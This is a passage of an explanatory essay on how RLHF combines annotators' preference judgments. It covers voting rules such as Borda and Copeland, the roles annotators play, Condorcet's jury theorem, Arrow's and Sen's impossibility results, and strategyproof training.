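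The explanation also treats each prompt separately. A real reward model learns from many prompts at once and can't fit opposite labels on two nearly identical questions about gun control, so it has to average them. This brings back the split opinions that the assumption removed. Averaging helps when the labels contain mistakes, but a pooled model can still make Borda-style compromises between people who disagree, despite the theorem.

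Xiao and colleagues call the good properties of current practice "largely incidental", a consequence of tight labelling budgets. They recommend a different procedure for developers who collect several judgments on each pair.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

That procedure keeps only the majority's answer for each pair. The reward model then minimizes

$$L_{\text{maj}}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} \mathbf{1}\big[P(y \succ z) > \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\, \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big),$$

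where the bracketed term is 1 if most annotators prefer $y$ to $z$ and 0 otherwise. The proof of the Borda theorem carries over with ones and zeros in place of vote shares. The sum of a response's vote shares becomes the number of majority contests it wins, so the fitted scores follow the Copeland rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that, when every annotator ranks every response, this method always gives the highest score to a Condorcet winner if one exists. It also respects unanimous preferences.

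In the running example, A, B and C tie under the Copeland rule, so they get equal scores and policy training doesn't favour any of them. The ideal policy for this prompt is therefore the unchanged base model. The developer has paid for 69 judgments that have no effect on the policy, even though 15 of the 23 annotators prefer C to A.

The method is also very sensitive to small changes. Suppose one of the four annotators who rank A first, B second and C third moves B above A. B now beats A by 12 to 11 and also beats C, so the scores rank B first, C second and A last. The loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow, so only a penalty on large scores keeps them finite. Under the ordinary pooled loss, the same change turns C's one-point Borda lead over B into a tie.

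Majority labels are hard to reconcile with another of the same paper's aims. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, Xiao and colleagues think it may be fairer for the model to give the answers in those proportions than to always give the first. Majority labels discard the proportions the model would need to match.

Xiao and colleagues say that each comparison usually has a single labeller, following the procedure OpenAI described for GPT-4. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects take majority votes, which requires several. Both practices exist, but nobody seems to have published a count, so it is hard to say which is more common. HelpSteer2, a public dataset from Nvidia, leaves out examples on which annotators disagreed strongly, according to *Diverging Preferences*. Such data lacks the cases where the choice of voting rule matters most, so a reward model trained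 on it has to extrapolate to them from cases where people agreed.

### Responses that nobody has ranked

Voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and a full ranking of them from every voter. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares this with reward modeling, where the possible prompts and responses are endless, each annotator sees a tiny part of them, and few annotators see any particular response. An election also ends with a winner, whereas a reward model has to predict how people would rate responses that didn't exist when they gave their judgments.

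Dai and Fleisig say the standard requirement that a majority's first choice must win has no clear counterpart in this setting, because picking one winner is no longer the main aim. They restate other requirements in terms of scores. In their version of unanimity, if everyone values one response more than another by at least some margin, the reward model must score it higher by the same margin, even if nobody compared the two during training.

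Generalizing to new responses and settling disagreement are separate problems, as Dai and Fleisig emphasize, and they criticize RLHF research for concentrating almost entirely on the first. Defenders of pooling can fairly say that a voting rule's guarantees on a three-response ballot reveal little about how it will behave on new prompts. However, a reward model trained on a jury's decisions can generalize just as a pooled one does. The practical obstacle is that a jury produces far fewer training examples.

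### The price of a jury

Suppose a developer can afford 90,000 labels. These cover 90,000 pairs with one annotator each, or 10,000 pairs with a jury of nine. The extra labels per pair make each result more reliable, but how much more depends on how divided people are. If jurors are drawn at random from a large population, the chances of picking the response that most people prefer are as follows.

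| Share of people who prefer the more popular response | One annotator picks it | A majority of nine picks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52% (like A over B) | 52% | 55% |
| 65% (like C over A) | 65% | 83% |
| 84% (OpenAI's agreement rate, if uniform) | 84% | 99% |

A nine-person jury hardly helps when opinion is almost evenly divided. It helps much more when the split is less even, but single labels then already favor the majority's choice on average, and a reward model can combine them across similar prompts. With a fixed budget, collecting one label on each of nine times as many prompts will often be more useful than collecting nine labels per prompt. I think this is the strongest practical argument for pooling, at least for tasks where similar prompts produce similar splits.

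A developer who asks only one person about each pair can't distinguish a 12–11 split from a unanimous preference, and so can't check the claim that annotators mostly agree or find where it fails. The developer needs several people to label at least some of the pairs before concluding that more repeated labelling is unnecessary.

A developer could instead start with two annotators and add seven more only when they disagree. If the first two agree 73% of the time, this takes an average of $2 + 0.27 \times 7 \approx 3.9$ labels per pair, less than half as many as a full jury needs. This method would miss half of the evenly split pairs, because the first two annotators would agree by chance half the time.

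### How much still rests on human comparisons

How much this matters depends on how much of a model's training still uses pooled human comparisons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* says all the leading laboratories use RLHF, but the company statements it cites concern early systems such as Google's Bard. No leading developer seems to have published the share of its training signal that comes from human comparisons in 2025 or 2026, so any percentage would be a guess.

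Developers now have several other kinds of feedback, including judgments that language models make by applying written principles. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said in its 2025 report on the R1 model that it used automatic checks to reward answers to mathematics and coding problems, but kept learned reward models for general questions of helpfulness and harmlessness.

Automatic checks take over the tasks where pooling was least controversial, because when annotators disagree about arithmetic, at least one is wrong. Human comparisons are then most useful for tone, taste and refusals, and *Diverging Preferences* found annotators divided on these subjects, among others. The pooled reward model may therefore influence a smaller part of training than it did in 2022, but one where the choice of aggregation rule matters more.

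When a language model is the judge, a new voting rule for human annotators has no direct effect. But the judge's preferences may come partly from earlier pooled human comparisons, and the old rule would then still shape training through the judge.

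## Whether annotators are voters

People who argue about voting rules assume that annotators are something like voters, but that may be wrong. A developer hires annotators, tells them what to look for, and stops using those who do the work badly. Someone paid to check eggs for cracks has no say in what counts as a cracked egg. If annotators have that kind of job, the developer needs to combine their answers accurately but doesn't owe them a fair share in the outcome.

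Coyne, of the University of Toronto, thinks developers rarely make clear what role they want annotators to play, and distinguishes three. On the *extension* model, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case, and try to answer as the designers would. A designer who disagrees with an answer can overrule it. On the *evidence* model, annotators know or notice something that the designers don't, so a designer who ignores them may be making a mistake. The evidence can concern a fact, such as the right dose of a drug, or a community's standards, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. On the *authority* model, annotators form a panel that Coyne likens to a "mini-legislature". Their answers bind the designers to some degree because of who the annotators are, whatever they know.

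The choice of model affects whom a developer should recruit and what happens to their answers.

| Role of annotators | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who tend to agree with the designers | Which response fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own labels | One verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
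| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether annotators agree | One verdict |
| Evidence about community standards | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement or designers' labels | The share of people on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement or designers' labels | A rule that the developer can defend as fair |

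If the 23 annotators in the running example are there to extend the designers' judgment, and the designers prefer A, then A is the right response and the 15 annotators who ranked C above A were wrong. In that case, a voting rule is useful only for cancelling out slips, and the developer can test any rule by checking how often it reproduces the designers' own labels. If the developer instead wants to learn the community's standards, the rankings already show them, and a rule that reduces a 12 to 11 split to "A beats B" discards the information the developer set out to collect.

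On the authority model, the developer needs a rule that the outvoted annotators have reason to accept. Coyne treats majority rule as the usual starting point, especially when the same people vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them. That defence doesn't apply to a minority that loses every time.

### What developers have asked annotators to do

Early projects treated disagreement with the researchers as a fault in the labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one in which researchers choosing among four responses agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to reduce this disagreement by training labellers closely, answering their questions and giving them feedback.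 Their labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of choices between two summaries, where guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

OpenAI took a similar approach with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues compared candidates' judgments with their own when flagging sensitive text and ranking responses. They also graded the candidates' written answers to delicate prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. They used soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They write that they aligned the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

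Coyne quotes that statement as a clear case of extension. In the paper, however, it is one of several caveats about whose preferences shaped the model. It comes after a caveat about the labellers' own preferences, and the paper also mentions the customers who wrote the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues seem to be listing influences on the model rather than saying that labellers should only imitate them.

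The selection test may also have mattered less than it appears. OpenAI hired a second set of labellers from the same suppliers without testing them. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the selected labellers did, and agreed with one another slightly more often (77% of the time, compared with 73%). This is better evidence about ordinary prompts than about the sensitive ones the test was mainly for.

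Coyne also complains that the instructions left labellers unsure whose idea of "helpful" or "harmless" to apply. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to consider "which output would you rather receive" from a customer assistant. That sounds like a request for the labellers' own preferences, and OpenAI had chosen them partly because they shared the researchers' judgments. Coyne calls this confusion *fragmentation*. Some labellers guess at company policy while others give their own opinion, and no aggregation rule can separate the two kinds of answer afterwards.

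Anthropic gave its annotators more freedom in a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant. Coyne quotes its researchers, who "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". The researchers chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. Coyne classes this as evidence, but points out that the researchers also discussed hard cases with workers on Slack, which let the researchers' own views back in. The classification is debatable, because a developer who wanted to poll a community, or to let a panel decide what "harmful" should mean, might give the same instruction.

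*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) requires the developer of a classifier, such as a program that flags toxic comments, to decide openly whose judgments count. The developer specifies how many seats on a jury go to annotators with particular characteristics. A model trained on the existing labels predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. The system then draws many juries that fit the specification, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

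The number of jury seats a group gets can decide whether a comment is flagged. Suppose members of the group that a comment targets would rate its toxicity at 0.9, everyone else would rate it at 0.3, and the system flags any comment with an average rating above 0.5. If the group has two of the twelve seats, the average is 0.4 and the comment stays up. With six seats, the average is 0.6 and the system flags it.

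Coyne classes jury learning as a case of authority because it matters who the jurors are. But the developer chooses the jury's makeup, and the jurors never see the comment being judged, so the authority seems to belong to the developer. The method does make the developer's choice visible without making anyone a voter, and that visibility is much of what supporters of explicit aggregation want.

### Juries and facts

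When a question has a right answer, a developer can use votes to find it without caring whether the annotators have any right to decide. The classic argument is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose $n$ judges, with $n$ odd, choose between two answers. Each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

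If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 for any individual accuracy $p$ above one half.

If $p$ is below one half, the theorem's conclusion reverses, and adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. When each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right only about 25% of the time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that fits this pattern. If most annotators don't notice certain forms of discrimination, a model trained on majority labels will learn to overlook them too. Hiring people who do notice might help, but hiring more annotators like the current ones won't.

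Shared errors also weaken the result. Suppose persuasive falsehoods fool every judge on a quarter of the questions, and each judge is right 80% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 60% of the time overall, and a majority of 11 does about as well as before, at 74%. But adding more judges can never raise the majority's accuracy above 75%, because they all fail on the same questions. Chatbots can write fluent falsehoods, so annotators who judge their answers quickly are probably prone to this kind of error.

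Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common label from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If three independent judges were each right 72% of the time, their majority would be right about 81% of the time. Shared errors could explain the shortfall, but so could inconsistency in the researchers' own labels.

The theorem has no application at all where there is no right answer, as when annotators simply want different things from a chatbot.

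### Voting rules as estimates

Majority rule also gives the best guess, in a statistical sense, when there are two options and the judges are independent, equally accurate, and right more than half the time. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains that it then picks the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, which is the answer that makes the observed votes most probable.

Peyton Young, an economist, worked out in 1988 what Condorcet's approach implies for more than two options. Assume that there is one correct ranking and that each judge gets each pair right with probability $p$, independently. The probability of the observed judgments, given a candidate ranking, is then proportional to

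$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of individual judgments that the ranking matches. In the running example, the order B, C, A matches 39 of the 69 judgments, more than any other order. It is therefore the most likely correct ranking for any $p$ above one half, and it is also the ranked pairs result.

A developer who only needs the best response should instead, for each response, add up the probabilities of the two rankings that put it first. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand and judges are right 60% of the time, B has a 55% chance of being the best response, C 39% and A 6%. If judges are right less than about 54% of the time, C becomes the most likely to be best. This fits Young's general result that the Borda winner is the most likely best option when judges are barely better than chance.

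Different assumptions about errors can favour Borda. Suppose judges place the correct response first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7, and order the other two at random. Each Borda point then doubles a response's odds of being correct. C, with 25 points, is twice as likely to be correct as B, with 24, and 32 times as likely as A, with 20.

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) showed that only some common voting rules have this kind of justification if votes are independent given the correct outcome. Without that restriction, every rule has one, so the fact that some pattern of errors would support a rule is little reason to use it. The developer needs to know how annotators actually err, and could find out by testing them on questions with known answers.

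The same arithmetic can also describe a vote about what people want. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) proves that a rule maximizes voters' total utility, for some way of assigning utility, exactly when it is a maximum-likelihood estimate for some pattern of errors. Borda points, for example, can represent either satisfaction or evidence. A developer can therefore adopt an explicit voting rule while denying that annotators are voters.

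Whether annotators are judges or voters affects how to weight them when some know more than others. The best estimate gives each independent judge a weight of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the judge is right. A doctor who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the doctor outweighs four such people who disagree with her. This weighting is sensible for a question about a drug dose. If the annotators represent the public, giving one of them more than four times the weight of another would be much harder to defend.

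### Who authorized the annotators?

Nobody elected the people who label a developer's data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that their researchers, labellers or customers are the right source of preferences. Coyne agrees that the job itself doesn't give a single annotator authority over anyone.

The best available reply is to select annotators at random. Coyne draws on Alexander Guerrero and Eric Shoemaker, two philosophers who argue for choosing legislators by lot. If everyone has the same chance of serving, nobody can complain that the developer picked people it favored. But random selection alone doesn't give annotators the powers of a citizens' assembly, which can hear evidence, argue and ask for other options. An annotator usually works alone and chooses between two responses that the developer supplied.

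Conitzer and colleagues also mention that the people a system affects could elect representatives to give feedback for them, or pass their say to someone they trust, who could pass it on again. Either would come closer to authorization in the ordinary sense. But probably few people would bother to vote for annotators, and those who did might not be typical.

Any such panel would still depend on the developer's consent. Coyne compares this arrangement to a government setting up an independent agency, but a law usually protects an agency from a minister who dislikes its decisions. A developer bound only by its own promise could dissolve the panel as soon as it disliked a vote.

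A related objection is that voting lets developers avoid blame. On the extension model, the company remains responsible. Coyne thinks the other two models spread responsibility to some degree, since they give the company a reason not to interfere. He also warns against *misattribution*, where a developer advertises that the public or independent experts decided while it keeps control in practice. A developer would be doing this if it selected annotators for their agreement with its designers and then called them representatives.

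This objection is stronger against misleading descriptions of a vote than against voting itself. A developer that holds a vote still chooses the prompts, the candidate responses, the panel and the rule, so it can't easily deny responsibility for the result. But a vote can have authority as well as provide evidence. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to reach the truth and because their members are randomly selected.

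### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that annotators don't express preferences. They call it a *goodness-of-a-kind* judgment when an annotator says that one response is less harmful than another. A judge at a dog show can rank a poodle first without wanting to own one. On this view, the aim is to learn about a standard from the annotators' answers, not to satisfy the annotators.

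Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but the vote leaves out the law and the copyright holders, who the paper suggests might have a veto. More generally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people with a stake in a system to negotiate standards suited to its role, so that an assistant follows the norms of good assistance and a self-driving car follows the rules of the road.

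This is a strong argument against treating a tally of preferences as the goal of training, but a weaker one against voting. Appeal court judges are supposed to apply the law rather than their own tastes, and they still vote when they disagree about what it requires. Annotators who share a standard may also need to vote when they disagree about how to apply it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that developers will have to combine judgments. They want developers to choose the rule for how well it serves a stated social aim. For judgments of harmfulness, they consider giving priority to the annotators whom the harm would affect most directly. This priority could be a matter of justice or of evidence, since those people tend to know more about the harm.

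If negotiations fail, they suggest aligning a system with norms that people would hypothetically agree to. But a developer who has to work out what those norms are has at least as much discretion as one who picks a voting rule. They have a better answer for systems that hardly affect outsiders, where each party can run its own system. They also expect people to agree on standards more easily than on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences, which seems right, though people would still disagree over how the standards apply.

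### Whether AI needs democracy

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for broad and direct public participation in governing AI. He argues that such participation doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions and uses so many resources that it leads to injustice. He also thinks it would create moral blind spots and be the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to ask for it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the public bodies that already carry out collective decisions.

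His complaint about resources applies better to a plan for millions of people to vote on chatbots than to a panel of a few hundred whom the developer would pay for labels anyway. The duplication argument is convincing where the law already settles the matter, as it often does with defamation. It is less convincing for the tone of an answer about gun control, which democratic governments mostly leave to the company. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* answers this kind of view by arguing that outside democratic control can't be the whole solution, because AI influences democratic processes. If voters get their political information from chatbots, the companies have some influence over the public that is meant to supervise them.

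Supporters of participation can also object to calling a tally of annotators democratic. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Sætra et al., 2022) criticizes the "Democratic AI" project, which trained a system to design economic policies that most people preferred. The paper argues that democracy involves more than majority voting and finding the most popular policy. The 23 annotators can rank A, B and C, but they can't propose a fourth response or dismiss the developer.

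Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, defend public input without relying on the annotators' authority. They argue that aims such as being "helpful, honest and harmless" give too little guidance and leave out the need to justify what AI systems do. In their view, AI should instead be aligned with principles that result from processes designed to treat people's claims fairly. On this view, someone whom a chatbot defames has a claim even if she has never labelled a response.

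If people's claim to a say depends on how a system affects them, giving every annotator an equal vote may be unfair. Ouyang and colleagues similarly suggest that when text affects a minority group disproportionately, labellers from that group might deserve more weight. Fairness is therefore a better argument for stating the aggregation rule than for counting every annotator equally, because a developer can't justify a rule to people without telling them what it is.

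### Different roles for different questions

Coyne proposes that developers break annotation into separate questions and give each its own procedure. Designers would decide style, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. A sample of the community would show what people find offensive. Annotators would supply evidence about factual accuracy, and a representative panel would have authority over political controversies.

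This removes some of the disputes. If B and C in the running example differ only in tone, the developer can choose C without having to defend the Borda count to the 13 annotators who prefer B. The proposal also requires annotators to judge each quality separately, which costs more but lets the developer know what they were judging.

Someone still has to sort the questions, and that person can decide the outcome before anyone judges a response. Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. He acknowledges that the election has a factual answer, but gives the decision to the panel because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Another designer might reasonably group that question with questions about drug doses, where no majority could overrule the facts.

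The developer then has to combine the separate results to choose one response. Suppose a neutral answer on gun control repeats some doubtful statistics and gets 0.7 for accuracy, while an answer that takes a side gets 0.9. On the political question, 70% of the panel prefer the neutral answer and 30% prefer the other, so the developer scores them 0.7 and 0.3. If accuracy and the panel's preference count equally, the neutral answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. If accuracy has three-quarters of the weight, the other answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Whoever set the weights therefore decided what the chatbot would say, even though the panel had authority over the political question.

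Coyne recognizes the problem and replies that any method that ends in a single reward has to weight different values, so the pooled reward model faces the same difficulty. Coyne adds that a developer can treat the weighting as one more question, to be settled by the designers, by evidence or by a panel. Both points are fair, but someone must still choose which of the three sets the weights.

In practice, designers have set the criteria that annotators apply. During InstructGPT's training, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers had reasons for the difference, including the difficulty of deciding when a model should refuse a request. Still, the example shows how much designers can change what annotators' judgments mean without changing the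 annotators or the voting rule.

A panel could set the weights instead, preferably before it knew which responses they would favour. Or the developer could avoid weights by discarding responses that fail an accuracy check and letting the panel choose among the rest. With a pass mark of 0.6, both gun control answers pass and the panel picks the neutral one, but at 0.8 only the answer that takes a side passes. The developer would have to fix the mark before seeing the panel's votes, because otherwise it could choose a mark that overrules them.

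## What the impossibility theorems rule out

However a developer sorts the questions, some of them will still need a rule for combining people's rankings. Arrow's theorem shows that every such rule breaks at least one of a short list of reasonable requirements. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, it covers any method that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. It asks for the following:

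- The method works for any rankings that people might submit.
- The result is a genuine ranking, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each person ranks A against B. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and it means that opinions about C can't affect the order of A and B.
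- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference between any two options always prevails.

Arrow proved that no method does all five.

Comparing the options two at a time and following the majority meets every condition except that the result must be a ranking. In the running example, majorities prefer A to B and B to C, so a ranking would have to put A above C, but 15 of the 23 annotators prefer C to A.

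An example with three people shows why a cleverer method can't avoid the impossibility. Suppose a method respects independence and treats all people and all options alike. It must then settle every two-to-one split in the same way. If the three people rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Always siding with the majority produces a cycle, and so does always siding with the minority. Calling every two-to-one split a tie fails too. If two people rank A, B, C and the third ranks C, A, B, then A ties with C and C ties with B, so A must tie with B, although all three people prefer A to B. Arrow's theorem is more general because it replaces equal treatment with the much weaker requirement that nobody be a dictator.

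### The theorem also binds the pooled reward model

A pooled reward model never produces a cycle, because its scores always form a ranking. Where it matches the Borda count, it also accepts any combination of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. By Arrow's theorem, it must then violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

In the running example, C has 25 Borda points, B has 24 and A has 20. Suppose the nine annotators who rank B, C, A switch to B, A, C. No annotator's preference between B and C has changed, but the totals are now 29 for A, 24 for B and 16 for C, which puts B above C. A reward model fitted to the new comparisons would also switch to ranking B above C.

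The other rules in this debate fail in the same way.

| Rule | Change in the rankings | Effect on two responses that nobody reconsidered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda count (and the pooled reward model) | Nine switch from B, C, A to B, A, C | C above B becomes B above C |
| Ranked pairs | The same | B above A becomes A above B |
| Copeland rule (and majority labels) | The same | A tied with B becomes A above B |
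| Instant runoff | Nine switch from B, C, A to C, B, A | A above C becomes C above A |

The theorem applies whether someone chose the rule or it came with a loss function. It also applies when annotators give comparisons instead of full rankings, because each annotator's comparisons follow from their ranking. A real reward model may also violate unanimity, as noted earlier.

### Whether universal alignment is impossible

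*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule can train a model while treating everyone equally, and that RLHF can't align a model with everyone's values.

Arrow's theorem is compatible with treating annotators equally. The Borda count, ranked pairs and instant runoff all count every annotator equally, but they violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. The 23 rankings are enough to show, without any theorem, that several fair rules pick different winners.

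Mishra bases the claim about everyone's values on a different result, which the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen proved that no method of choosing can always respect unanimous preferences and also let at least two people each decide a matter that is private to them. *Aggregation* retells his example of a prude, a lewd man and a scandalous book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, the lewd man will read the book and the prude won't, though both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

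Mishra's version has two annotators and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. One annotator ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra says that respecting each person's rights puts "not fascist" above "complicated" and "complicated" above "fascist". That order is a consistent ranking, and it respects the only preference the annotators share, "complicated" over "fascist", so it doesn't lead to the inconsistency Mishra claims.

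Sen's theorem shows only that some combinations of preferences create a conflict. It doesn't support Mishra's stronger claim that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorem also applies to any way of making the choice, including a developer deciding alone.

Mishra recommends building models for particular groups or tasks instead of one model for everyone. This helps when people care only about the answers they themselves get. But *Aggregation* points out that people often have "nosy" preferences about AI systems, such as not wanting strangers to get instructions for building a bomb. Giving each person their own model doesn't satisfy these preferences.

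Dai and Fleisig warn against the broader misreading that Arrow's theorem proves democracy based on direct public input is untenable. They argue that which requirements are worth insisting on depends heavily on the decision. For example, a developer might reasonably give up independence when choosing the tone of a poem, but refuse to let anyone be a dictator on political questions.

### Weakening independence

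Since any workable rule has to give up some desirable property, most voting theorists look for the least harmful concession. Maskin's weaker form of independence, described earlier, allows a rule to also consider how many options people rank between the two being compared.

The Borda count satisfies this condition because of the way its points add up. Let $k_i$ be the number of options that annotator $i$ places between B and C, and let $s_i$ be $+1$ if the annotator prefers B and $-1$ if they prefer C. Then

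$$\text{Borda}(B) - \text{Borda}(C) = \sum_i s_i\,(1 + k_i).$$

Nothing else about the rankings affects the gap. In the running example, the gap is −1. When the nine annotators move A between B and C, each contributes 2 instead of 1, so the gap rises to 8. Arrow's condition forbids the resulting reversal, but Maskin's allows it.

However, Maskin's condition doesn't always single out the Borda count. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy it and other sensible requirements but differ greatly from Borda. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that Maskin's conditions do lead to Borda when there are more than three candidates and a finite number of voters. A developer with three responses per prompt therefore needs a further reason to prefer Borda.

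The cost of this concession is the sensitivity to added responses that the near-duplicate examples showed.

### Restricting preferences

Majority voting can't produce a cycle if people's preferences follow a simple enough pattern. The best-known is *single-peaked* preferences, where the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Preferences over answers to political questions sometimes look like this, with a neutral answer between two partisan ones. If preferences are single-peaked and the number of people is odd, the median person's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

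With three options, preferences are single-peaked if nobody ranks the middle one last. The 23 annotators' preferences aren't single-peaked, because each response is someone's last choice. But only the four who rank A, B, C put C last. If those four ranked A, C, B instead, C would be the middle option and would beat A by 15 to 8 and B by 14 to 9.

A developer can't require annotators' preferences to fit a convenient pattern. Responses also differ in accuracy, tone and length, so they can rarely be ordered along a single dimension. Even when they can be, as with answers on gun control that range from one side to the other, an annotator who prefers any clear position to a neutral one will rank the neutral answer last.

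Even when preferences are single-peaked, the pooled reward model can violate independence. In the earlier colour example, three people rank blue, red, green and two rank red, green, blue. These preferences are single-peaked because nobody puts red last, but Borda still picks red although most people prefer blue. If the two who put red first moved blue above green, blue would win by 8 points to 7, even though nobody had changed their mind about red and blue. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) finds more generally that the Borda count respects independence only when people's possible rankings are very limited, with few possible winners.

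### Lotteries and strength of preference

A developer can also use a maximal lottery instead of a ranking, but users who ask the same question can then get different answers.

The remaining option is to collect cardinal data. If everyone scores the responses on a shared scale, the developer can rank B and C by their average scores, and nobody's opinion of A affects the result. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the method uses only rankings. But the developer then has the same trouble comparing people's scores and preventing exaggeration as with separate reward models.

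### Rewards for dishonest answers

Rankings also give people reasons to misreport their preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved this for rules that pick one winner without using chance, where at least three options can win. Unless such a rule makes one person a dictator, someone can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

In the running example, the nine annotators who rank B, C, A want B to beat C, which leads by one point. If two of them falsely report B, A, C, the totals become 22 for A, 24 for B and 23 for C, and B wins. B also wins if three of them do this, but with four, A ties with B, and with five or more, A wins, which is the result they like least. They therefore need to know the other rankings and agree on how many of them will lie.

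Lying is easier with numerical scores. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks a response deserves 3 and expects two others to give it 6. Honest scores have a mean of 5. If the evaluator reports 0, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to 3. The median is 6 in both cases, so the evaluator gains nothing by lying. The median is *strategyproof* here, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, provided each person only wants the result to be as close as possible to the score they honestly think is right.

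That proviso matters because annotators may care more about which response wins. Suppose the response with the highest median score wins. One annotator honestly scores P at 7 and Q at 6. Two others score P at 5 and 9, and both score Q at 8. Q wins by 8 to 7. If the first annotator raises their score for P to 10, P's median becomes 9 and P wins.

### Strategyproof training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem extends to model training. MaxMin-RLHF can be manipulated, and so can a method that learns each person's reward and maximizes the average.

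The proof for the averaging method uses two annotators and two features of a response, such as directness and warmth. One annotator values only directness and the other only warmth. A balanced response has 0.5 units of each, while a blunt one has 0.75 units of directness and no warmth. If both annotators report honestly, the balanced response wins with a total benefit of 1 to 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like directness, the balanced response's reported total falls to 0.5 and the blunt response wins. The first annotator's true benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

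A strategyproof training method, one where no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences, can perform very badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ annotators, any such method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. With 23 annotators, that is about 4%. The proof reduces training to voting, where a strategyproof rule must either obey one fixed person or choose between two fixed options, and then finds preferences for which both kinds of rule give terrible results. It doesn't show that a typical group of annotators would lose close to this much.

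One proposed compromise estimates how much each annotator values every feature and takes the median for each feature separately. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result, to allow for errors in these estimates. Annotators can gain less by lying as everyone labels more comparisons. However, this guarantee assumes that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. *Aggregation* gives a likely exception, in which a very helpful response may unavoidably carry some risk of harm.

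Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, are more optimistic. They consider a model that chooses between two responses to each query, and assume that people value a response by a weighted sum of its features. A developer can then hold a separate vote on each query that records only which response each person supports. People can't exaggerate their preferences in such a vote, and supporting the response they like less can only hurt them.

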